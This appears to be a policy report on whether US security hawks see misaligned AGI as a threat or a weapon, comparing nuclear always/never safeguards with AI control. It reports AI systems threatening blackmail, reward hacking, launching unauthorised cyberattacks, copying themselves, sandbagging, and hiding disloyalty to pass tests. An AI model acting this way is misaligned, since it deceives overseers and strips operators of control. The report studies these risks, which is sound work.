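# Do national-security hawks treat misaligned AGI as a threat or as a weapon?

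## The question, the terms and how the cases are read

American defence officials and China specialists often say the United States must reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across all or nearly all cognitive tasks, before China does. They disagree about what the country would then have. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) that superintelligence would be the "most powerful weapon" mankind had ever developed. In March 2025 Jim Mitre of RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US military, told senators in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* that an AGI might come to "resist being turned off".

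The question is whether the people who most want AGI as a weapon also worry most that it could resist them. One might expect them to, because a weapon that resists its owner is a poor weapon. Eleven cases bear on this question, from the old nuclear rule that a weapon must always work when properly ordered and never go off otherwise, to the reactions when AI agents broke into outside computer systems in July 2026.

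Those break-ins have made the question less speculative than it was when Aschenbrenner and Mitre wrote. AP reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that by December 2026 leading models had carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, and some heads of the companies that build them were asking governments for supervision. President Trump, who regards the industry as critical to global competition, had bristled at anything that might hinder it.

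### The terms

Writers use "AGI" for machines of different ability. Mitre told the senators it would have human-level or superhuman intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* sets a higher bar, a system that does almost any task better, cheaper and faster than a person. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who left OpenAI, uses "superintelligence" for something close to this, AI systems that are "better than the best humans at everything" and also faster and cheaper. The difference matters for control because people can check the work of a machine about as able as they are, much as they check one another's, but nobody knows how well they could check a much more capable one. This report uses "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than the best people in virtually every field.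 Where an author defines it differently, the case includes that definition.

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order, which the White House announced in a *Fact Sheet* (2026), replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch. The week before, John Croxton (2026) had pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'*, published in Defense One, that the phrase was already a term of art. The order applied the existing legal definition of AI to the new term and gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new definition, as Gulf News reported in *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*. US government documents from after that date may therefore use "super intelligence" for ordinary AI, such as a spam filter.

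Misalignment is an AI system pursuing aims that its developers or operators did not intend. If a manager pays call-centre staff for each call they close, some will learn to hang up on difficult customers. A program that learns from the same score will learn to do the same, without malice, because it isn't scored on helping anyone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by a large international group of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes experiments in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were right but no better at getting them right. A model can also learn the wrong goal from a good score. One game-playing agent learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

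Misalignment on its own is not always dangerous. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a professor "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you". Nobody at Microsoft had intended this, and the company soon restricted the chatbot.

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Definitions differ on how severe the situation must be. Bengio and colleagues count only cases where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts that wording because it restricts the term to catastrophes, which need their own kind of emergency planning. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" and leaves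 open whether they might regain it. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is broader still, covering any system that deviates from its designers' rules. Bing's threats would arguably qualify under the bill but would not under the Bengio definition, since Microsoft simply changed the bot.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, compared these texts for Apollo Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI. They proposed grading events by how much harm they do and how hard they are to stop, on a scale from "deviation", which people can contain fairly easily, to human extinction. Without such a scale, they argue, officials may raise false alarms over small faults and miss the early signs of large ones. They also found that American defence documents have long used "loss of control" for other things, including an enemy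 seizing a weapon and the theft of information, so the phrase in a Pentagon text is weak evidence of concern about misaligned AI.

A system can be misaligned without anyone losing control of it, as happened with Bing. Control can also be lost without misalignment, through a plain malfunction, which Stix and colleagues allow for, or because a person deliberately orders a system to escape supervision. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) separates open defiance from a slower loss of control, in which people hand over important decisions, under competitive pressure or out of trust, until they are no longer making them. A headquarters that lets software choose targets because the enemy's software is faster could lose control this way without the machine ever disobeying an order.

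A decisive advantage is a lead large enough to let one state defeat or coerce all others. Mitre's example is a cyberattack so thorough that the victim cannot retaliate. A national-security hawk is a policymaker or adviser who prioritizes military and technological rivalry, especially with China. The term is not meant as criticism.

### Four dangers under one name

Security documents often run together four dangers that have little in common except the technology.

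Loss of control means that an AI system stops obeying, whoever owns it, or that people gradually surrender their decisions to it. Three other dangers are separate. A rival might get the system first. Someone might steal it by copying its weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. Or someone might misuse it, as when a person with no training gets step-by-step help with a weapon. In these three cases the system is still doing what some person wants, and the danger comes from that person.

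A letter from November 2026 shows how easily they mix. Its authors were Senator Mike Rounds, the Republican who had chaired Mitre's hearing, and Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat. They wrote to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who also leads the president's new task force on AI. According to bdnews24, in *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026), they cited:

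- flaws that AI had found in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web
- rogue AI that disrupted banking services
- data breaches at Japanese companies
- a Chinese-made Qwen model that tried, during tests by the Canadian firm Cohere, to connect to a server in China without authorisation

Attackers could misuse the PHP flaws unless defenders repair them first. The breaches are ordinary theft, of data rather than models. The banking item, if the description is right, is disobedience. The Qwen item would be an engineering problem if the model did something its makers never intended, and espionage if it did what they built it to do.

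In fairness to the senators, someone defending a bank's network has to stop an intrusion whichever of these dangers caused it. The senators asked for defensive AI tools and strong security standards for autonomous agents, and both would help against several of the dangers at once. But the differences matter when the government chooses policy before any intrusion happens. Building faster addresses the fear of a rival, guards and encryption protect against theft, and screening users prevents some misuse. None of these makes a machine obey, and building faster may use up the time needed to work on obedience.

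The dangers make one another worse. If China copies an American model, the American lead shrinks, leaving less room for a cautious pause. Aschenbrenner builds a good part of his case on that link. The link is a reason to trace how one danger leads to another, but they are still different dangers.

### Wanting a thing and fearing it

A state can sincerely fear a device and still want it, so hawks need not see misaligned AGI as only a threat or only a weapon. During the Second World War, physicists on the American bomb project asked whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and kept building after their calculations satisfied them that it would not. In June 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority, and in July it exploded two more bombs at Bikini Atoll.

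The comparison between AGI and the nuclear bomb is limited. People feared that an enemy or a reckless leader would use the bomb, or that it would go off by accident, but nobody thought it would have goals of its own. The ability to plan, adapt and act without instructions would make AGI useful in a conflict, and the same ability would make it hard to stop.

A hawk therefore has selfish grounds for caring about alignment. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that the point of winning the race is to develop AI in a way that "makes it work for us rather than against us", and that for this "you need safety". Others share his aim of staying ahead of China but reject his worry about safety. Vice President J.D. Vance told an audience in Paris in February 2025 that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", and TIME found that many of the technology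 investors and officials around the second Trump administration regarded talk of existential risk as a pretext for censorship. They see the warnings as the bigger hazard, because heeding them would slow America down. Still others think a race defeats its own purpose by making loss of control more likely.

### Four questions for each case

1. Does the author or speaker name loss of control as a danger of its own, apart from theft, misuse and a Chinese lead?
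2. Does any money, duty, test or legal power go with the words?
3. When safety and speed conflict, which gives way?
4. Whose loss of control does the speaker fear: America's own, the rival's, or both?

A policy document can propose some of the remedies for misaligned AGI without naming the problem. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, TIME noted, did not mention AGI or losing control of superhuman systems. Yet the plan called frontier AI systems "poorly understood" and urged agencies to prioritise research on control, robustness and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model.

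More often, a danger is named but nobody is required to act on it. In September 2026, six technology chief executives signed an accord with Trump under which internal and external auditors would assess safety. AP described it as voluntary, and Trump encouraged the companies to police themselves. California's Senate Bill 53 has more force. According to Stix and colleagues, it includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers should identify, respond to and report. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would have the Department of Energy assess how likely such events are, but it would impose no obligations unless passed.

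Decisions are a better guide than statements to how hawks view speed. Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high" (STL.News, *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy*, 2026, via Reuters). His task force had just received 120 days to examine AI's risks and opportunities. He mentioned the risk of delay but not of haste, though this is one sentence from an interview and he may have said more. Sullivan told TIME that he saw no contradiction between safety and trying hard to win. He may be right much of the time, but his answer doesn't show what he would do if a test threatened to delay an American system by six months while a Chinese one moved ahead. Better evidence would be a case where someone delayed a system, waived a test or gave up a contract.

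The policy a speaker favors tends to depend on which country's failure they fear. Someone who fears only that China will lose control of its AI has one more reason to race and to withhold chips, while someone who fears an American failure will want tests at home. Ro Khanna, the top Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, fears both. "Neither the US nor China wins if humans lose control of this technology", he wrote to the heads of three Chinese AI companies, as IANS reported in *US lawmaker warns of catastrophic AI risks* (2026). He asked them about kill switches and international verification, and in a separate letter he asked Clayton for formal intelligence assessments of the threat from increasingly powerful AI.

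### What public words can show

Nearly all the evidence is what people have said or signed in public, which is an unreliable guide to what they privately think. In 2022 Sullivan began a series of meetings in the White House Situation Room to prepare for the arrival of AGI, with officials from Defense, State, Energy, Commerce and the intelligence director's office, among others. He has since told TIME that the government must take "the possibility of dramatic misalignment extremely seriously". He mentions exercises that pitted American moves against Chinese ones, but the details of the meetings remain classified, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the time was spent on China and how much on an AGI that nobody could stop.

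Silence is just as hard to interpret. The Action Plan might leave out loss of control for political reasons, even if its drafters worried about it. Dean Ball, who worked on the plan in the White House and left in August 2025, gave TIME a simpler explanation, that most people in the administration thought the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself at an accelerating rate, was "overblown and unlikely to happen". Ball was well placed to know, but he is only one source, and he was speaking long before the break-ins of 2026. A person can also doubt an intelligence explosion and still expect ordinary systems to misbehave.

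Speakers have interests as well. In March 2025 OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, told the White House that DeepSeek, a Chinese company with a cheap and capable new model, showed that the American lead was narrow and shrinking, and he asked for less regulation. The lead may really have been shrinking, but OpenAI stood to gain if officials believed it was. Interests also affect the choice of terms. A Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), described the renaming of AI as part of an attempt to repair the technology's poor public image.

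Public statements show what people were willing to be held to and what they thought their audience would accept. Testimony to a Senate committee commits a speaker more than a television remark does, and an order with a deadline and a budget commits them more than either. The judgements on the cases therefore concern what people wrote, signed, paid for and stopped. Here, "feared" means that a person expressed a fear, and how strongly they privately believed it remains a guess.

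## Nuclear weapons: always ready, never used without orders

American officials had to control an immensely destructive weapon long before anyone worried about AGI. Their rule is that a nuclear weapon must always work when the president orders its use and must never go off otherwise. The president must be able to use a weapon at once, even after it has sat unused for decades. Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers many of the non-nuclear parts of American warheads, made a documentary about the rule called *Always/Never*. In announcing the film, Sandia said "never" has to cover accidents, equipment failure, human mistakes and malicious intent.

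The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma, and it recurs throughout *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), his study of civilian control over American nuclear weapons. Most steps that help with one half hurt the other. An enemy can be fairly sure of retaliation if bombers stand loaded on the runway, their crews have everything they need to use the bombs, and a general may act if Washington is destroyed. But the same arrangements give a confused crew, a rogue officer or an electrical fault more ways to cause an unauthorized detonation.

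Deterrence makes "always ready" a very demanding requirement, because an enemy who thinks a surprise attack would stop the launch order from getting through has a reason to attack. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, the political scientist Scott Sagan wrote that politicians had asked the nuclear commands "to do the impossible". The commands had to be able to destroy an enormous variety of Soviet targets at any hour of any day, in any conceivable circumstances.

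Feaver distinguished two ways of managing this: assertive control, in which civilians keep the means of using a weapon, and delegative control, in which they hand the weapons to officers and trust them. In the late 1940s control was so assertive that a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, had custody of the bombs. By the end of the 1950s the armed services held most of the bombs, which would have been little use in civilian custody against an attack that left only minutes to respond.

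### The fight over the locks

By 1960 the aircraft of NATO allies in Europe also carried American nuclear bombs. Late that year Harold Agnew, a senior scientist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, talked to an American soldier near some German fighter-bombers armed with them. The soldier did not know what to do if someone tried to misuse the bombs. Agnew told him to "just shoot the bombs", according to The National Interest's *When to Shoot a Nuclear Bomb With Your Gun*, because bullets would very probably disable them. Agnew recalls the episode in a Sandia Labs film described in Burr (2014), *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety*.

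Sandia's engineers had a better answer, the permissive action link, which is a coded lock inside the weapon. The weapon cannot arm until someone enters the right code, which its crew does not have until higher command sends it. Later versions shut the weapon down after several wrong guesses. Eisenhower had shared weapons with the allies, and Kennedy wanted more assurance that nobody could use them without the president's consent. In June 1962 he ordered locks for the nuclear weapons assigned to NATO forces.

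Many officers had reasonable objections to the locks. A lock is one more part that can jam, and the code has to travel from Washington to a bunker under attack, when the lines are most likely to be dead. The Navy kept the locks off its missile submarines throughout the Cold War because a submarine may be out of contact when war starts. It relied instead on procedures that required several officers to act together.

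The Air Force accepted codes for its Minuteman missiles, but how seriously it took them is in dispute. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote in 2004 that for years the code was eight zeros and the crews all knew it. The Air Force has told Congress that it never used such a code. If Blair was right, the Air Force installed the safeguard as ordered but made sure it would never hinder a launch.

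### Goldsboro and Damascus

Coded locks guard against people. They do little about fire, falls and stray current, which need safeguards of their own.

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell out. One came down under its parachute. The break-up had pulled out the rods that a crew pulls to release a bomb, so this one went through most of its arming steps. When it hit the ground it produced a firing signal. One switch, which the crew had to set from the cockpit, was still on "safe" and stopped the signal.

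Parker Jones, a safety supervisor at Sandia, reviewed the accident in 1969 and concluded that a single simple low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. He thought it credible that a short circuit during the break-up could have moved that switch to "arm". The journalist Eric Schlosser obtained Jones's memo while researching *Command and Control* (2013). Bill Stevens, one of the Sandia engineers in the film, took a calmer view of the same facts, remarking that one can say either that the bomb worked exactly as its designers meant it to or that every switch but one operated.

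Schlosser builds his book around a later accident. On 18 September 1980, an airman working in a Titan II missile silo near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a heavy socket, which fell down the shaft and pierced one of the missile's fuel tanks. Hours later the fuel exploded, killing one airman and throwing the nine-megaton warhead out of the silo. The warhead landed nearby and did not detonate. Its safety devices had held, although the missile and the procedures meant to stop a falling tool had failed.

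The Air Force had known the Titan II was dangerous. A propellant leak at a silo in Kansas had killed two airmen in 1978. But the missile carried the largest warhead in the American missile force, and the Air Force kept it on alert.

Sandia's engineers found ways to make accidents less dangerous without making weapons much less ready. One is the "strong link", a switch that keeps the firing circuit open unless it receives a distinctive signal that stray current is very unlikely to imitate. Another is the "weak link", a part that fails early in a fire and disables the bomb before the strong link can give way. In 1974 Sandia warned the government that many older weapons lacked such devices. Schlosser describes how the services put off refitting or retiring them for more than fifteen years, despite pressure from the engineer Robert Peurifoy.

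### An example with invented numbers

The argument over locks is partly about how much reliability to give up to prevent unauthorised use. The following figures are invented to illustrate the trade-off. Without a lock, half of all attempts at unauthorised use succeed, and 2% of valid orders fail because of ordinary faults. A simple lock cuts successful misuse to 5% of attempts but raises failed orders to 4%. A strict lock cuts successful misuse to 1%, but 10% of valid orders fail because codes get lost or arrive late.

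Suppose also that an unauthorised attempt and a valid order are equally likely. A setting's score is the chance of each error multiplied by its penalty, added together, and lower scores are better. If both errors have a penalty of 100, the simple lock scores 5% of 100 plus 4% of 100, which is 9.

| Setting | Both errors cost 100 | Unauthorised use costs 1,000, failed order 100 | Unauthorised use costs 100, failed order 3,000 |
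|---|---|---|---|
| No lock | 52 | 502 | **110** |
| Simple lock | **9** | 54 | 125 |
| Strict lock | 11 | **20** | 301 |

Each lock setting is best for some people, depending on how bad they consider a failed order compared with an unauthorised detonation. The strict lock is best if a failed order is less than two-thirds as bad, while leaving the weapon unlocked is best only if a failed order is more than about 22 times as bad. People who agree on every fact about the lock can therefore still choose different settings.

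Beliefs about the enemy can affect the choice as much as the losses assigned to each error. In the earlier case where both errors carry a loss of 100, if a war scare makes a valid order thirty times as likely as an unauthorised attempt, the scores are the same as in the last column and the unlocked weapon scores better. So an official who believes war is near can drop a safeguard without having become careless. But a scare also brings false alarms, exhausted crews and officers who think the order must be on its way, all of which raise the chance of unauthorised use. He will miss this if he updates only his estimate of the enemy.

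### What carries over to AGI

Few writers have applied always/never to AGI by name, but much of it fits. An AI agent defending a power grid against Chinese hackers could fail to cut off an intruder when ordered to, or it could cut off a hospital that nobody told it to touch. Requiring a person to approve every step would make the agent less likely to cut off the hospital but more likely to fail against the intruder, since hackers do not wait for approvals. The calculation for locks on nuclear weapons explains why operators would be under pressure to drop the approvals in a confrontation with China.

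Developers can also apply positive human authorisation, the principle that a weapon stays inert until a person acts, to AI. They can withhold passwords, money and network access from an AI system and release them one task at a time, rather than rely on persuading the system not to cause harm.

A third lesson, which Peurifoy's campaign suggests, is that somebody outside the service that wants the weapon ready has to look for faults and keep complaining about them. For military AI, that job falls partly to the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation. A Senate committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would have this office check that autonomous systems hold up against enemies who adapt, as the Arms Control Association reported in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut the office by two-thirds. The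 committee also wants a record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, the kind that let Jones learn from Goldsboro.

### Where the comparison fails

The one switch that held at Goldsboro had to withstand only the physical effects of the crash, but a misaligned AGI might look for ways around whatever blocks it.

A bomb also changes little after it is built, apart from aging, which inspectors monitor. Developers, by contrast, keep training AI models and connecting them to new tools after release, and a model can work out new methods in the middle of a task. A safety certificate for last month's version may not apply to the current one.

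Another difference is that an AI model can be copied. A coded lock is built into a single bomb, and a thief who wants two bombs has to steal both. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it on other machines without the safeguards that surrounded the original. If the model itself has a dangerous flaw, every copy has it, so a thousand copies may fail in the same week.

The most troublesome difference is that an AI system, unlike a bomb, could hide a fault on purpose. Suppose testers give an AI system 10,000 orders and it carries out every one. If failures came at random, as they roughly do in a fuse, the testers could be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. Now suppose there is a one-in-ten chance, again an invented figure, that the system has aims of its own and obeys only because disobedience in a test would get it retrained. A loyal system and a disloyal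 one would both pass all 10,000 tests, so the chance of disloyalty would still be one in ten afterward.

Such a system would look perfect under the "always" half of the rule. It would fail the "never" half only when it had something to gain and nobody could stop it. Testers cannot easily recreate those conditions. Sandia can drop or burn a bomb to see what happens, but someone would have to give an AI unsupervised control of a real weapons network to find out what it does with it. Testers can use a simulation instead, but it works only if the system cannot tell that it is in one.

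The arithmetic assumes a system that recognises every test and never slips, and present systems are not that good. In a March 2026 essay for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Paul Scharre wrote that AI systems in tests have lied, tried to blackmail users, tried to make secret copies of themselves, and deliberately underperformed. It is somewhat reassuring that testers caught these systems, but a system that concealed its aims perfectly would not be among his examples. Scharre called such scheming "a new kind of insider threat" for militaries, which makes it more like the rogue officer than the faulty switch.

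The nuclear rule was meant to handle insider threats, and one part of the old practice may help even against a misaligned AGI. The US military screens people with nuclear duties for reliability and allegiance, but it also requires two people to act together and keeps the codes for locked weapons elsewhere. These safeguards can still work when the screening has missed someone. Similarly, restricting what an AI system can reach does not depend on knowing what it wants. The protection weakens if the system can find flaws in the restrictions that its guards have missed, and an AGI with military value would probably be good at that.

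### Danzig's warning from inside

Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, anticipated some of this in *Technology Roulette*, which CNAS published in May 2018. He accepted the reasons for seeking military superiority and was writing for the people who seek it. He predicted that "the American national security establishment will lose control of what it creates" on a number of occasions and in a number of ways.

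Danzig reasoned that new military technologies such as AI and synthetic biology are complex, opaque and interact with one another, so accidents, sabotage and unplanned effects should be expected. Superiority strengthens deterrence, but deterrence only discourages deliberate harm and does nothing to prevent mistakes. Other countries also soon acquire whatever the United States invents, often with lower safety standards and less money to spend on safety. Each American advance therefore puts more dangerous systems in careless hands, and he concluded that progress towards superiority should be expected to increase the risk of losing control.

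That is nearly the reverse of the usual hawkish argument, in which the leader has room to be careful. It does not quite refute that argument, because a leader may still be better placed than a follower to write the safety rules, and Danzig did not argue that the United States would be safer in second place. He gave no probability for the risk because he thought nobody could estimate it reliably.

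He advised the military to plan for failure by putting some of the effort it spends on enemies into rehearsing accidents, and by designing systems that people can recover after something goes wrong. He thought it might be impossible to regain control of a technology once a country depends on it. He also wanted Washington to help its opponents control their own systems, through agreed ways of reporting accidents, shared controls and treaties, since a pathogen or AI system that escapes in another country could become an American problem.

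Danzig's "loss of control" includes sabotage by people and leaks of germs as well as disobedience by machines. Although he was not writing about AGI in particular, he named accidental loss of control as a danger separate from enemy attack, and he feared that both Americans and foreigners could lose control.

General James Cartwright, a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, joined Danzig at the report's CNAS launch, along with officials from the research agencies of the Pentagon and the intelligence community. Their presence shows interest, but the report came with no obligations or funding. In a later ChinaTalk interview about AI and cyber operations, Danzig was still criticizing the Pentagon, this time for a rigid, siloed structure that gives both fields too little weight.

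He concluded that keeping "humans in the loop", the remedy officials mention most often, brings "little and declining benefit". That poses a problem for the rules on nuclear use.

### Who may decide on a launch

When Biden met Xi Jinping in Peru on 16 November 2024, they agreed that people must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House readout. Jake Sullivan told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before, according to the White House transcript, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle* (2024). He added that nobody had feared either government was about to give AI control of its nuclear weapons, as Free Malaysia Today reported in *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). He called the agreement a good place to start.

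The affirmation is one sentence in the account of a meeting. It is not a treaty and sets up no inspections, and Biden has since left office. *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024) reported that his memorandum on AI, three weeks before the affirmation, had already repeated the American position that a human should stay in the loop for informing and executing nuclear decisions.

American law goes a little further. Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025, reproduced in the AGORA collection of AI laws and policies, sets a policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". Those safeguards include "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use, which puts the old engineering principle into statute. But the section contains no penalty, reporting duty or test, and "should not" is weaker than a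 prohibition. Encode, an advocacy group that helped write it, said in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the section allows AI in early warning and strategic communications.

Several senators have since tried to turn the rule into a ban. Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, introduced a bill in March 2026 to forbid the Pentagon from using AI for "launching or detonating a nuclear weapon". Her office argued in its summary of the *AI Guardrails Act* (2026) that the launch decision "should remain solely with the Commander in Chief, not machines", however good the machine's advice. Slotkin does not oppose military AI in general, and the bill begins with the statement that the United States must "aggressively adopt" AI to stay ahead.

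In June 2026 the Republican-controlled Senate Armed Services Committee put a similar prohibition into its draft defence bill for 2027. It would bar AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", the Arms Control Association reported. The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI. The senators evidently saw no conflict between expanding military AI and keeping it out of this decision.

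The ban was not law in mid-November 2026. A motion to begin debate on the Senate bill failed in July, and the House passed its own version. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reported in its *Defense Readout* (2026) that staff were negotiating a compromise and that both bills would expire on 3 January 2027 if Congress did not finish. Jack Reed, whose bill with Senator Chris Coons supplied most of the Senate wording on AI, is in line to chair the committee when Democrats take over, so the idea may well survive even if the bills expire.

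All these texts protect human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they cover much less of what leads up to it. The Senate draft does not cover AI that selects nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed to ban. The Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026) has published a bill that would put every Pentagon use of AI in nuclear command, control and communications in a "high-consequence" category. Without a measure like this, a president could make the decision entirely himself and still base it on a warning, a target list and a casualty estimate that all came from the same model.

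In September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided it was a false alarm, partly because he did not trust the system and partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than a handful of missiles. He was useful as a human in the loop because he had his own reasons to doubt the machine. Danzig's pessimism applies most strongly to a person who has no such reasons, or no time to think of them.

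The rules also cover only nuclear weapons. An AI agent that shut down another country's power grid on its own initiative would not break them, and no comparable rule gives the president sole authority to connect an AGI to military networks.

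## What "control" and "security" mean to hawks and to alignment researchers

Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons, meaning that a person must make the decision to use them. American officials and AI researchers use "control" to mean at least four other things, and they use "security" almost as loosely. A hawk and an alignment researcher (someone who works on getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend) can therefore agree that AI must stay under control but support opposite policies.

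### Five meanings of control

An export control is a legal limit on what companies may sell or send abroad. The US government has used export controls for years to keep advanced AI chips from China. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* recounts that in 2026 it also imposed them on Mythos and Fable, two models from the American company Anthropic. These rules limit who can get a system but don't affect what the system does once someone runs it.

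Control can also mean possession. Aschenbrenner wrote in June 2024 that the core infrastructure for AGI "must be controlled by America, not some dictator in the Middle East". A data centre in Texas would meet that demand even if the model running there ignored its operators, though he worried about that too.

In the military, "command and control" means the authority and systems commanders use to direct their forces. On 19 August 2024, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, argued in *You Can't Win the AI Arms Race Without Better Alignment* that nobody should want an AI that sometimes confuses North Korea with Italy "in control of the nukes". The group was picturing an AI with the authority to give orders, whereas most alignment researchers picture one that disobeys people.

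Human control over a weapon means that a person chooses the target or approves the attack. For non-nuclear weapons, the Pentagon prefers the word "judgment" to "control". Its directive on autonomous weapons, reissued in January 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise judgment in advance, by deciding where and when to release a weapon that then picks its own targets.

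Alignment researchers use "AI control" to mean keeping an AI system from doing serious harm even if it is misaligned and working against its users. Three American agencies, NIST, the NSA and CISA, adopted a similar idea on 16 October 2026 in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. It defines an "SI control incident" as one in which AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits their operator has set. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary told the agent to do it, so the definition excludes cases where a hacker hijacks an agent or an operator orders a crime.

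The agencies' definition is broader than the Bengio definition of loss of control and the similar one in RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025), because it includes incidents in which the operator may stop the agent a minute later. In the sentence that defines a control incident, the agencies also use "controls" to mean the operator's barriers, the ordinary meaning in computer security.

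### Four meanings of security

National security is the protection of a country against its enemies. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, promised that commercial AI would "remain secure to our national security standards". Such a standard can require that a model contain no Chinese backdoor, or that it not help anyone make nerve gas.

In the AI industry, "lab security" usually means protecting model weights and research secrets from theft. The Center for AI Policy, for example, wrote in 2024 that unless companies keep out foreign hackers, "pouring money into R&D is like pouring water into a leaky bucket".

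Cybersecurity is wider, covering any computer or network that someone might attack. In a bulletin of 2 November, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the standards body NIST separated attacks on AI systems from harms caused by "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions". According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST may split its incident-response guidance the same way, with one part for cyberattacks and another for everything else. The practical reason is that an AI system can do harm without anyone breaking into it, and a team trained to look for an intruder will not find one.

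In Britain, at least, "security" now also covers safety from the AI itself. In a written statement to the UK Parliament on 24 February 2025, *AI Security Institute* (2025), the technology secretary Peter Kyle said that risks might come from people misusing models but also "from the models themselves".

### The Chinese words

Chinese officials' term for loss of control, *shīkòng* (失控), is an everyday word that people also use for a skidding car, an epidemic, or someone who loses his temper. In a speech about AI, it can mean a machine that escapes its operators or a technology that has got ahead of the regulators. Xi's June 2026 warning about "loss of control", quoted in English in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*, could have either meaning.

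Some Chinese texts are less ambiguous. In September 2024 a government standards committee published an AI safety framework that warned, in nearly the same terms alignment researchers use, of systems copying themselves, acquiring outside resources and trying to seize control from people.

The related word *kěkòng* (可控), "controllable", has a different history. Chinese officials have long asked for technology that is "secure and controllable", often meaning technology that does not depend on foreign suppliers. Aschenbrenner makes a similar demand for the United States. *Ānquán* (安全), the first half of the phrase, means both "safety" and "security", so the word alone does not show whether an official who promises it is talking about preventing accidents or protecting against enemies.

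### Two institutes drop the word "safety"

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, around the time of a summit that Britain hosted. Both governments removed "safety" from the institutes' names in 2025.

Kyle announced the British change on 14 February, at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the name "AI Security Institute" would reflect a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. All of these examples involve people misusing AI. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, and a partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory.

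Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Ten days later Kyle told Parliament that the new name better described what the team had always done, and that other programmes in his department dealt with bias. By this account the government dropped very little. But the February press release left out the danger from AI systems themselves, so a reader who missed the statement to Parliament could reasonably have thought that the institute had stopped working on that danger.

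The AI Security Institute kept working on alignment after it was renamed. It advertised for scientists on its Control and Alignment teams, whose stated purpose was to counter loss of control. By February 2026 its Alignment Project had funded 60 research projects, with total funding that the institute put at £27 million. That March, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a written answer to Parliament, the junior minister Kanishka Narayan said the institute was studying abilities that could help an AI system evade human control and how inclined models are to take misaligned actions. In a job notice from the same months, the institute said it was building a new team because models of how people might lose the ability to oversee or shut down AI agents were far less developed than those for cyberattacks or biological weapons. On 28 September it reported that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra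 carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than the company's earlier models.

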